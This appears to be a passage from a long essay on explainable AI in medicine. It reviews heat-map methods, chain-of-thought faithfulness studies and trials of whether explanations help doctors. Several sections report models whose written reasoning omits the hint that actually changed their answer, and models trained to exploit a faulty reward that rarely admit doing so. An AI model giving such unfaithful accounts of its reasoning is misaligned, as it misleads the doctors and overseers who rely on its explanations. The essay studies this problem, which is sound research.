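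Giving a reason also commits a person to a standard. If a doctor claims to take family history seriously, colleagues can point out when the doctor's prescriptions don't reflect that. They can do this even if family history played little part in the original decision, because the standard applies to what the doctor should do next.

Eleven of the 33 Plymouth doctors were clearly less likely to prescribe the drug to smokers, although smoking raises the risk of heart disease. Some doctors said that the drug would be wasted because smoking was the greater danger. Others hoped that withholding it would persuade the patient to quit, and some asked why they should help people who would not help themselves. A medical trial could test the first reason, but the last is a moral judgement that a patient or a medical board might reject. All three reasons lead to the same decision, so a model trained only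 on these doctors' decisions could learn to refuse smokers the drug without anyone knowing which reason was behind the refusal.

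## Are the explanations obtained from an opaque model true?

People can add explanations afterwards to a model that learned only from verdicts. Software can make a heat map of the parts of a scan that influenced a diagnosis, a language model can write reasons for its answer, and researchers can study a trained network to find out what it has learned. Each method sometimes gives a true explanation. But heat maps and written reasons often look convincing when they are wrong, and a doctor or a posek usually can't tell which are true from the explanations alone.

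### How a program computes a heat map

A network that classifies photographs contains many filters. Each filter responds to one visual pattern and produces a grid of numbers showing how strongly the pattern appears in each part of the picture. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a popular way to turn the last set of grids into a heat map for one diagnosis. The program first calculates how much the score for that diagnosis would rise if a filter's numbers rose slightly. It averages this over the whole grid to get the filter's weight. Then it computes the heat at each position:

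heat = the larger of 0 and (weight₁ × filter₁ + weight₂ × filter₂ + …)

Suppose one filter responds to ragged edges and has a weight of 0.5 for melanoma, and another responds to smooth skin and has a weight of −0.2. At the border of the mole their values are 4 and 1, so the heat is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. On clear skin nearby the values are 0 and 3, so the sum is −0.6, which the program replaces with 0. It then stretches the grid to the size of the photograph and lays it over the photograph in colour. The last grid is often only seven squares by seven, so the map marks a rough area.

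The sum mixes all the filters together, so the map shows where the evidence was but not what it was. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scan with a highlighted kidney. A doctor who recognises the kidney's shape may assume the network did too, but it could have responded to something else in the same place.

### The false hope

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) is the best-known criticism of such methods. Ghassemi and colleagues argued that, for decisions about individual patients, current methods were unlikely to make health workers trust AI, show how it decides or reduce its biases, although others had argued that explanations would do all three. They recommended thorough testing at the developer's own hospital and elsewhere, and warned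 against making explainability a requirement. Their position is close to London's, but they reached it by examining the explanations that hospitals could get in practice.

According to Cinà and colleagues, critics accept that explanations may help people study a model's general behaviour, but object that a doctor often has only intuition to judge whether the explanation of a single case makes sense. Cinà and colleagues answer that this applies mainly to images. If the explanation is that a patient's glucose level raised the predicted risk, the doctor knows what glucose is and can check whether the claim is plausible. They also think hospitals can have both testing and explanation, since developers could use explanations to discard an implausible model before running an expensive trial.

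Discarding a model on these grounds makes sense only if the explanation is faithful. A plausible but unfaithful explanation would lead people to keep a bad model.

### Tests of heat maps

The simplest test is to replace a trained network's weights with random numbers and see whether the heat map changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) did this both all at once and layer by layer. Randomising all the weights erases what the network learned, so a map that stays the same can't be describing what the network learned. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports that in this test the maps from a method called Guided Backpropagation hardly changed, while Grad-CAM's changed a great deal. A related test, also described in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), trains a second network on shuffled labels and checks whether its maps differ from the original network's.

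Passing is only a minimum requirement. A method can respond to the weights and still mark the wrong evidence.

Researchers often also check whether the heat map highlights the disease. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist reviewed 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans and judged that 37 highlighted a slice containing the lesion and none pointed to its core. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* compared maps for glaucoma with the parts of the optic disc that doctors consider important. The maps showed some agreement with those parts on the researchers' own images, but none on images from elsewhere.

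Such results are hard to interpret, because a heat map that misses the lesion may be true if the network missed it too. A map that highlights the lesion can also be false. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) discusses a set of brain scans in which a program can predict the tumour type from parts of the image outside the tumour. A heat map centred on the tumour would reassure a doctor, but it could be false if the network relied on those other parts.

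Researchers can test whether a heat map is faithful to the network by changing the image and measuring the network's response. In a deletion test, a program removes patches of the image, hottest first, and records the network's confidence after each step. If the map is right, confidence should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the hottest patches first.

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) ran these tests on a network that sorted breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and clear. The result depended on how they removed a patch. The table gives the average confidence over the whole deletion test, so a lower figure means a better map.

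| Order of removal | Patches painted black | Patches left out of the network's calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

When the program painted patches black, the best maps barely beat a random order and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. All three maps were clearly better than random when the program instead left the patches out of the calculation, even though the network and the maps were the same. Poolpol and colleagues suggest that black squares confuse a network that has never seen any, so its confidence collapses wherever they appear. A hospital that read only the black-square result could wrongly dismiss a useful map.

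Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested heat maps for models that answer written questions about chest X-rays. They divided each X-ray into 256 patches, covered one at a time with grey, and measured how much the model's answer weakened. They then compared this map of which patches mattered with the model's attention, a set of internal weights that developers often display as an explanation. The correlation was −0.10 for Google's MedGemma and −0.12 for Qwen3-VL, a general model, so the attention maps tended slightly to highlight the patches that mattered less. On a second set of X-rays, MedGemma's correlation was close to zero.

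Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation of 0.14. But it gave the same answer without the X-ray 99.1 per cent of the time, so it made almost no use of the image that an explanation could describe.

Sadanandan and Behzadan also applied Grad-CAM to two ordinary X-ray classifiers. Those maps matched radiologists' outlines of the disease better than chance, which suggests that the outlines were a workable standard. But one classifier's maps put only 21 per cent of their heat inside the outlines, about the same as the best maps for the question-answering models, which weakens the contrast between the two kinds of model. A poor map also doesn't prove that the model relied on the wrong part of the image. In one dataset, but not in another, the answers of a specialist model, CheXagent, depended strongly on the areas that radiologists had marked.

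### The hint experiment

Language models can explain themselves in sentences, which convey much more than a coloured patch. The main way to test whether these explanations are true is to add something to the input that changes the model's answer, then check whether the explanation mentions it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) applied this test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which write a chain of thought before they answer.

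They first gave the model a multiple-choice question and recorded its answer. Then they asked again with a hint added, for instance that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switched to A, the hint had very probably caused the change, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Claude's did so in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. In the rest, the chain of thought justified the answer on other grounds. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so readers could not assume that a more detailed explanation was more faithful.

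Young (2026) repeated the experiment in *Lie to Me* on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share in which the chain of thought acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently more likely to acknowledge the hint, and the rate varied a good deal with the kind of hint.

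| Hint | Acknowledged, when it changed the answer |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

These percentages depend heavily on the method. Young found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8 per cent of the time, almost twice Anthropic's figure for the same model. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge counted more kinds of mention, and the company serving the model may have updated it. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, got 59 per cent with a similar test. Across all 12 models, the rate was 69.7 per cent with one automatic judge and 82.6 per cent with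 another, on the same texts. Models in these experiments often left out what changed their answer, but the results don't establish how often this happens in ordinary use.

Someone who sees only the final reply learns even less. Young searched for words connected with the hint and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought, but in only 28.6 per cent of the replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the hint appeared in 93 per cent of the chains of thought and in none of the replies. Keyword searches are crude, but the gap appeared in every model. A company that hides the chain of thought from users may therefore be hiding the more faithful account.

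A planted hint is an unusual cause of an answer, and a model's explanations might be more accurate when it uses ordinary evidence. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested for unfaithful reasoning without hints, by asking models pairs of questions that cannot both have the answer "yes". A model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when the rivers are swapped, with a plausible argument each time. Something other than the arguments must have favoured "yes". Models that reason at length also gave such contradictory answers, but less often than other models.

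### Do models know why they made a diagnosis?

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave 100 questions from American medical exams to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without hints, the models got between 86 and 92 per cent right. The researchers then added a hint stating that a wrong option was correct. The models chose that option in 74 to 85 per cent of cases, and ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 92 per cent to about 27. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did.

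It is not very surprising that a model trained to be obliging followed an explicit instruction about the answer. But a doctor reading the explanation would have found a medical argument for a wrong diagnosis and no sign of where the diagnosis came from. The researchers could read only the explanations the companies' systems returned, and Young's results suggest that the hidden reasoning might have mentioned the hint more often. Newer versions of all three models have since been released.

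Afolabi and colleagues also tested reasoning without hints. Each model listed up to five steps, each tied to a phrase copied from the question. The researchers then blanked out these phrases one at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10 per cent of the removals changed the answer.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six other models with 150 questions. Removing a clinical concept that a model had cited changed its answer 23.3 per cent of the time (21 per cent when the original answer was right and 40 per cent when it was wrong). Bolla and colleagues conclude that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and then add respectable medical reasons.

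One of their examples suggests another reading. The question described a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, citing both the facial signs and the heart defect. Removing the heart defect changed the answer but removing the facial signs did not, so the researchers classed the facial signs as a rationalisation. But all these signs point to the syndrome, and a good doctor might make the same diagnosis from the heart defect alone and still be right to mention the facial signs.

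If three findings each suffice for a diagnosis and a model uses all three, removing any one of them doesn't change its diagnosis, so the model would score zero for faithfulness even if its explanation were true. Easy questions tend to contain several sufficient clues, and models tend to get them right, which could explain why correct answers scored lower than wrong ones.

The models' sensitivity to wording also weakens the scores. When Bolla and colleagues reworded each question without changing its medical content, GPT-4o-mini changed its answer for 16 per cent of the paraphrases, compared with 25 per cent of the removals. OpenBioLLM, the weakest model, did so for 51 per cent of the paraphrases and only 28 per cent of the removals. Some of the evidence that looked decisive may therefore not have been, because any change to the wording could have had the same effect.

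These studies give good evidence that medical explanations can be false, especially when something improper has influenced the answer. They give much weaker evidence that nine-tenths or three-quarters of the reasons in a normal explanation had no effect on the answer. False explanations still need to be measured separately, because a check for correct and complete reasoning won't find them. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes this point about the scoring schemes that medical schools and researchers use.

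Another test, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), cut the chain of thought short or inserted a mistake, then let the model finish. If the answer stays the same regardless of these changes, the text isn't producing it. How much the answers depended on the text varied a lot between tasks, so a model whose written reasoning determines its answers in arithmetic may not use it in the same way for diagnosis.

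### Exaggerating the deciding feature

Researchers can study a model as they would a natural object, instead of asking it for its reasons. In *Explaining in Style* (2021), Oran Lang and colleagues at Google introduced a way to do this for image classifiers. They trained an image generator alongside a classifier, so that the generator's controls corresponded to features that affected the classifier's decision. Turning one control might make a cat's ears more pointed and raise the classifier's score for "cat". A viewer sees the same animal with the feature weak, normal and exaggerated, and can name what changes.

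Unlike a heat map, the pictures show what changed as well as where. In 2024 Lang and others applied the method to medical images, including photographs of the eye, and asked a panel with several kinds of expertise to interpret the results. The panel recognised some features that doctors already used. Others were probably artefacts of how the data had come about, and a few were plausible signs that nobody had described before.

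*Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (Murtaza, 2026) uses a generator to draw a counterfactual scan, a version of the patient's own scan without the disease, and marks the difference between the two. The method depends on the generator changing only what matters. If it removes a tumour and also brightens the rest of the brain, the viewer can't tell which change altered the verdict. A feature the generator cannot draw will never show up.

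### Teaching people what a network has learned

The strongest sign that researchers have recovered real knowledge from a model is that people can learn and use it. In 2018, a Google neural network predicted patients' sex from photographs of the retina with an AUC of 0.97. Eye specialists could not do this and had not known it was possible.

In a 2023 study in PNAS Nexus, Parsa Delavari and colleagues tried to find out which features such a network was using. They trained their own network, looked through heat maps of its decisions and wrote down 14 guesses about how male and female eyes might differ. They then measured these features in new photographs. Nine of the guesses held up, and five of those held up again in a further set. Male eyes had longer blood vessels with more branches, for example, and a darker area around the optic nerve. The researchers then taught the features to 26 ophthalmologists,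 who had been no better than chance at telling male from female eyes but did much better after the training.

The heat maps in this study served only to suggest ideas, and the measurements ruled out the bad ones, so it didn't matter if some maps were misleading. This is safer than showing one map to a doctor who has to make a decision. The ophthalmologists learned something true about eyes, because the measurements proved that the eyes differ, but the network may or may not have relied on those differences.

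Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere tried the same thing with chess in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, so there were no human reasons that could have been lost in its training. The researchers searched its internal calculations for patterns that guided its choice of moves. They kept those that were rare in human games and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples. They then turned these patterns into puzzles for four leading grandmasters, who solved some, studied AlphaZero's answers to others and went on to a fresh set.

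All four players did better on the fresh puzzles, though with so few of them, practice may account for part of the improvement. The researchers passed on the concepts through examples, without having to put them into words either. Polanyi's medical student learned to read X-rays in a similar way, but also heard a radiologist comment on the pictures.

Sometimes researchers can't find an adequate explanation. Judy Gichoya and colleagues, including Ghassemi and Oakden-Rayner, reported in 2022 that networks could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists can't do, with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99. None of the obvious explanations they tested was enough to account for this. Predicting race from body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and predicting it from the patients' diagnoses gave 0.61. The networks still succeeded on images that the researchers had filtered until people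 could no longer recognise them as X-rays.

In 2024 William Lotter traced part of the signal to technical differences in how hospitals take and process the images, but no one has fully explained it. A diagnostic network could use the same information without anyone noticing, and could treat patients of different races differently as a result. A heat map would not help a doctor notice this, because there is no visible feature to highlight.

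### Does training for correct answers spoil the reasons?

If developers reward a model only for correct answers, nothing in the training requires its reasoning to stay readable. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), by Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI, tested this with school mathematics problems. With more training for correct answers, the model solved more problems, but people found its solutions harder to check. Reviewers with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes judging these solutions as they did judging solutions from a less trained model.

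To remedy this, the researchers trained the model together with a smaller one, the verifier, which learned to judge whether a solution was correct. They rewarded the larger model for correct solutions that the verifier accepted. In other rounds, it had to write wrong solutions that the verifier would accept, which gave the verifier harder examples to learn from. People then became better at checking the larger model's honest solutions, although only the verifier had checked solutions during training. The larger model's accuracy rose about half as much as it had with training for correctness alone. For this task, at least, there was a trade-off between accuracy and readable reasons, which counts against the view that developers never have to choose between them.

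DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that its reasoning model R1-Zero, trained by rewarding correct answers in a fixed format, wrote chains of thought that mixed languages and were hard to read. Adding a reward for keeping to one language made the text clearer but the model slightly less accurate. Later that year, Arun Jose examined 14 reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. Many of them, though not the Claude models, wrote passages that neither people nor other models could follow, then gave a clear final answer. These passages were more common when the questions were harder.

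The strange passages had some use. When Jose made one model continue from only the readable parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell by 53 per cent. Yet when a model tried the same question many times, its less readable attempts were no more likely to be right than the more readable ones. Unreadable text may be partly a useful shorthand and partly a harmless by-product of training.

Training a model for correct answers seems to affect the readability and the faithfulness of its explanations differently. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1, which was trained this way, described the influence of a cue 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without this training. In Anthropic's study, more of this training at first made Claude's reasoning more faithful, but faithfulness then levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on another. Chua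 and Evans offer some evidence that the loss of faithfulness comes from reward models, which are programs that score answers by how much people would like them. Rewarding explanations for their appeal may therefore produce appealing explanations that are untrue.

Training can also directly reward a model for using a bad reason. Anthropic's researchers trained models with a scoring system that wrongly rewarded them for following a hint. The models learned to follow it but, as Young notes, mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. A hospital's data can create the same kind of problem. A model trained on the Plymouth doctors' prescriptions would be rewarded for refusing smokers the drug, whatever reason it gave.

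### When writing out the reasons makes answers worse

Writing out their reasoning usually helps language models, but it makes them worse at some tasks where deliberation also harms people. In a classic psychological experiment, people who had described a face in words were worse at picking it out from a group. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024), Ryan Liu and colleagues gave AI models versions of six tasks on which deliberation harms people's performance. The models also did worse on three of them when they wrote out their reasoning.

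One task was to recognise faces. Another used strings of letters that followed hidden rules. The models saw valid strings and had to decide whether new ones were valid, which people do better by intuition than by trying to state the rules. On this second task, OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons before answering, scored 36.3 percentage points lower than GPT-4o did when it answered immediately.

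In the third task, the models had to learn labels for a list of vehicles, getting feedback as they went. One feature predicted the label most of the time but had exceptions, so the safe method was to remember each vehicle's label. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes through the list when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, it kept going back to the general rule and needed an average of 12.5.

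On the other three tasks, written reasoning did not consistently hurt performance, and on some it helped. Liu and colleagues think this is because people and models have different limits. For instance, deliberation can overload a person's working memory, while a model can still access everything in its context.

The tasks on which accuracy fell resemble the skills that experts find hardest to put into words. Expert chick sexers probably recognise rare types by comparing them with remembered examples, and a dermatologist may do the same with an unusual mole. Requiring a model to reason through such a case in words could make it less accurate. Letting it answer first and explain later avoids this problem, but then the explanation can't have produced the answer. As a compromise, developers could try a model that reports which past cases the new one most resembles. The models tested date from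 2024, and newer ones may have overcome some of these difficulties.

### Testing whether a rationale is the real one

A model's rationale implies how it will judge cases it has not yet seen, so researchers can check the rationale against those judgements. Suppose a model permits the stew and writes that the milk was less than a sixtieth of the whole. It may instead have responded to the word "drop". Researchers can test which explanation is right by asking the model four versions of the question.

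| Milk in the pot | Word in the question | Verdict if the stated rule decides | Verdict if the word decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than a sixtieth | "drop" | Permitted | Permitted |
| Less than a sixtieth | "splash" | Permitted | Forbidden |
| A twentieth | "drop" | Forbidden | Permitted |
| A twentieth | "splash" | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Only the two middle rows distinguish between the explanations. Cases like these are probably rare in any archive of real questions, because people seldom call a large spill a drop, so someone has to write them. A proper test would use many such pairs and compare their effect with that of harmless rewording, which was large enough in the medical studies to blur the results. It should also change several facts together, to avoid penalising a model that has more than one good reason for its answer.

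The same approach works for scans if the changes look natural. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) uses an image editor to alter each area that experts have marked on X-rays, and keeps only the cases in which the alteration changes the model's answer. The researchers then know that the area mattered to the model, so they can score a heat map against what the model used instead of what a radiologist would have used.

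Developers can also test an explanation method on a model whose reason they already know. They could train a network on photographs in which a ruler lies beside every melanoma and no benign mole, confirm that its classification changes when they add or remove the ruler, and then apply the method. If the method highlights the ragged border instead of the ruler, it has failed. Highlighting the ruler is evidence that it works, although it might still miss a subtler cause, such as the unknown signal of race in X-rays.

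All of these tests examine a model's inputs and outputs. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports the objection that they measure whether the outputs are consistent, not how the model works inside. Hoffman had the same difficulty with human judges, since two different calculations can give identical ratings in every case. A rationale that passes has named the facts that decide the verdict, which is what a posek or a doctor most needs to know, but the model may combine those facts differently from how it describes. To check how it combines them, researchers would have to find the quantity inside the network that represents the proportion of milk, change it without changing the question, and see whether the verdict changes from "permitted" to "forbidden".

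## Do explanations help people catch a model's mistakes?

Even a true explanation helps a patient only if it helps the doctor make a better decision. In several large experiments, explanations made people follow a model more often, whether it was right or wrong. The clearest exception was a task where people could check the explanation themselves.

### The break-even calculation

Suppose a hospital can choose between an opaque model that diagnoses 90 of every 100 patients correctly and an interpretable one that gets 87 right. If doctors follow the opaque model blindly, 90 patients get the right diagnosis. Doctors who read the interpretable model's reasoning might correct c of its 13 mistakes and wrongly overturn w of its 87 right answers, so that:

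correct decisions = 87 + c − w

The interpretable model comes out ahead only if c − w is more than 3. But doctors can also override an opaque model, for instance because its answer doesn't fit the patient's history. If they correct c₀ of its mistakes and overturn w₀ of its right answers, the interpretable model wins only if:

(c − w) − (c₀ − w₀) > 3

| Model and users | Model right | Mistakes corrected | Right answers overturned | Final decisions right |
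|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque, followed blindly | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Interpretable | 87 | 6 | 2 | 91 |
| Opaque, with careful users | 90 | 3 | 1 | 92 |
| Opaque, with distrustful users | 90 | 2 | 6 | 86 |

If doctors use the opaque model carefully, it reaches 92, and the interpretable model would need c − w to be above 5 to beat it. If they distrust the opaque model, the interpretable model would do better even if they followed it blindly. Hatherley and colleagues have this possibility in mind when they argue that doctors may make poor use of a model they cannot understand.

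The same sum also works with rates. If a is the model's accuracy, k the share of its right answers that users keep, and r the share of its mistakes that they correct:

final accuracy = a × k + (1 − a) × r

If a model is 87 per cent accurate and its explanations make doctors reject one more in every hundred right answers, the explanations must also make doctors correct nearly seven more in every hundred mistakes to keep overall accuracy the same. That second figure rises as models become more accurate.

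Most experiments show people the same model's answers with and without an explanation, and few compare two models of different accuracy. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) calls the difference an explanation makes to people's accuracy its behavioural value. It reanalysed an experiment on spotting deceptive text and found that all three kinds of explanation had reliably helped. In the example above, an explanation would need a behavioural value of more than three percentage points to make up for the less accurate model.

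### Biased predictions and image explanations

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised trial in JAMA that tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. For six patients they also saw predictions from an AI model, which the researchers had deliberately biased in three of the cases. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

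Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the predictions added or took away.

| Predictions | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations reduced the harm from the biased model by about 2.3 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have made no difference. Even a reduction of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians worse off than with no AI. With the standard model, the explanations added about 1.5 points, half the gain required in the break-even example.

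A smaller experiment with specialists had a similar result. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes how 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with a model's predictions, and then with heat maps as well. The predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent. The heat maps brought it to 88.5, an increase that was not statistically significant.

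### Skin diagnoses by doctors and by the public

Language models can give reasons in words, which might be easier to assess than a heat map. In August 2026, Nature Medicine published a study of such explanations in skin diagnosis. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), predictions alone improved doctors' accuracy by 25.8 per cent, compared with 17.7 per cent when a written explanation was added.

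An earlier version of the study, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), shows that these figures are percentage points. In it, 153 primary care doctors each examined 12 photographs and typed in their diagnoses. Without help, their first diagnosis was right in only 11.5 per cent of cases. The 8.1-point difference between the two kinds of help was not statistically significant. Its confidence interval ran from 20.7 points in favour of the prediction alone to 4.4 in favour of the explanation. The interval was this wide partly because only about 40 doctors received each kind of help. Doctors given the "prediction alone" also saw the model's confidence.

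The model was right in about 79 per cent of cases, but the doctors who used it were right in only about a third. Most of this gap arose because doctors didn't accept the model's correct answers, and there is no sign that written explanations made this happen less often.

Wrong predictions hardly lowered the doctors' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the doctors' expertise. But the doctors were right only about one time in nine to begin with, so their accuracy could not have fallen much. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence that expertise helps, because the students relied on the model more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong.

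Xu and colleagues also asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the model was right about 10 of them. The table shows how many percentage points people's accuracy changed after they saw each kind of help.

| Help | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
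| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

People did best overall with the written explanation, even though it made them worse at resisting mistakes, because it led them to follow the model more and the model was right five times out of six. If the effects in the table stayed the same, the explanation would produce better results than the bare prediction only with a model that was right more than about 58 per cent of the time. People would have scored 83 per cent by copying the model every time, but they averaged 75.8 per cent with its help.

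People without medical training also had trouble telling good explanations from bad ones. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that they found vague or generic explanations more convincing. In one case, the model had mistaken a harmless but unusual mole for melanoma, and the explanation was that the mole's two halves didn't match. That is a textbook sign of melanoma, but a dermatologist would probably know that some harmless moles are asymmetrical too, while most patients would not.

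### Experiments in which explanations helped

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result for explanations. The study gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Some radiologists had no AI help, and the rest saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a chain of thought leading step by step to one diagnosis. Compared with no help, the short answer raised accuracy by 5.0 points, the list by 2.5 and the chain of thought by 12.2.

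The chain of thought therefore beat the short answer by 7.2 points, well over the break-even figure. But asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also raised the accuracy of its diagnoses from 75 to 80 per cent. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three versions were right or all three were wrong, they found no significant benefit from the chain of thought. That comparison leaves out the cases where the advice differed most, and the chain of thought still had an advantage in a separate analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct.

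When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, the radiologists followed the chain of thought 30.4 per cent of the time and the short answer 30.6 per cent, so step-by-step reasons did not help them reject more mistakes. With the ranked list they followed wrong advice 80.0 per cent of the time, perhaps because a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth.

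Explanations have also helped dermatologists a little. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists scored 79.9 per cent with a model's predictions and 82.7 per cent when they also saw its explanations. Accuracy improved for 34 of them and fell for 20. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) found that explanations increased clinicians' trust but not their accuracy.

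A trial in The Lancet Digital Health tested 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians on head scans that might show bleeding. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that participants lost more accuracy by ignoring correct advice than by following wrong advice. When the AI was right and marked the relevant area of the scan, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI. At those odds, a reader who is normally right 80 per cent of the time would be right about 88 per cent of the time. But this figure covers only cases in which the AI was right, and it compares explained predictions with no AI, not with unexplained predictions.

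The largest benefit came in a test of verbal logic. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave 80 people ten questions each from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, chosen so that the AI got four of the ten wrong.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Corrected it when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
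|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who read the language model's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, and they were the only group to beat the AI's own score of 60 per cent. The question contained everything needed to check the argument, so a reader could find the faulty step. A posek reading a model's argument about the stew may be in a similar position, because they can look up the rule and ask the cook about the milk. But a patient who reads about an irregular border has no such way to check whether it matters.

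This success might not carry over to a more accurate model. If a model were right 90 per cent of the time, and people kept 89.2 per cent of its right answers and corrected 47.5 per cent of its wrong ones, they would score about 85 per cent. That is still much better than with the answer alone, but five points worse than copying the model.

### How fluent reasons lead to over-reliance

Over-reliance means following advice even when it is wrong. A fluent explanation can encourage over-reliance because readers treat a good argument as evidence for the answer, and a language model can produce a good argument for a wrong answer as well as a right one.

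In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people guessed whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student had passed a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made people follow the prediction more often, whether it was right or wrong, and didn't significantly change their accuracy.

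People also feel surer after reading an explanation. In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, 27 people worked on visual puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed at about 49 per cent when they saw an explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after the answer, then rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation.

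Citations can have a similar effect on doctors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions alone. They then saw an AI's answers with sources, judged whether the sources supported those answers, and could change their own. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 errors and abandoned 23 right answers, raising their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

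When a physician was wrong and the AI was right, the physician switched to the right answer 76.9 per cent of the time if a source seemed to support it, and 34.0 per cent if none did. When the physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These last numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive sources at random. The physicians had some reason to trust such sources, but they relied on them too heavily. The AI was right 92.9 per cent of the time when most raters judged that a source supported its answer, and 65.8 per cent when they did not.

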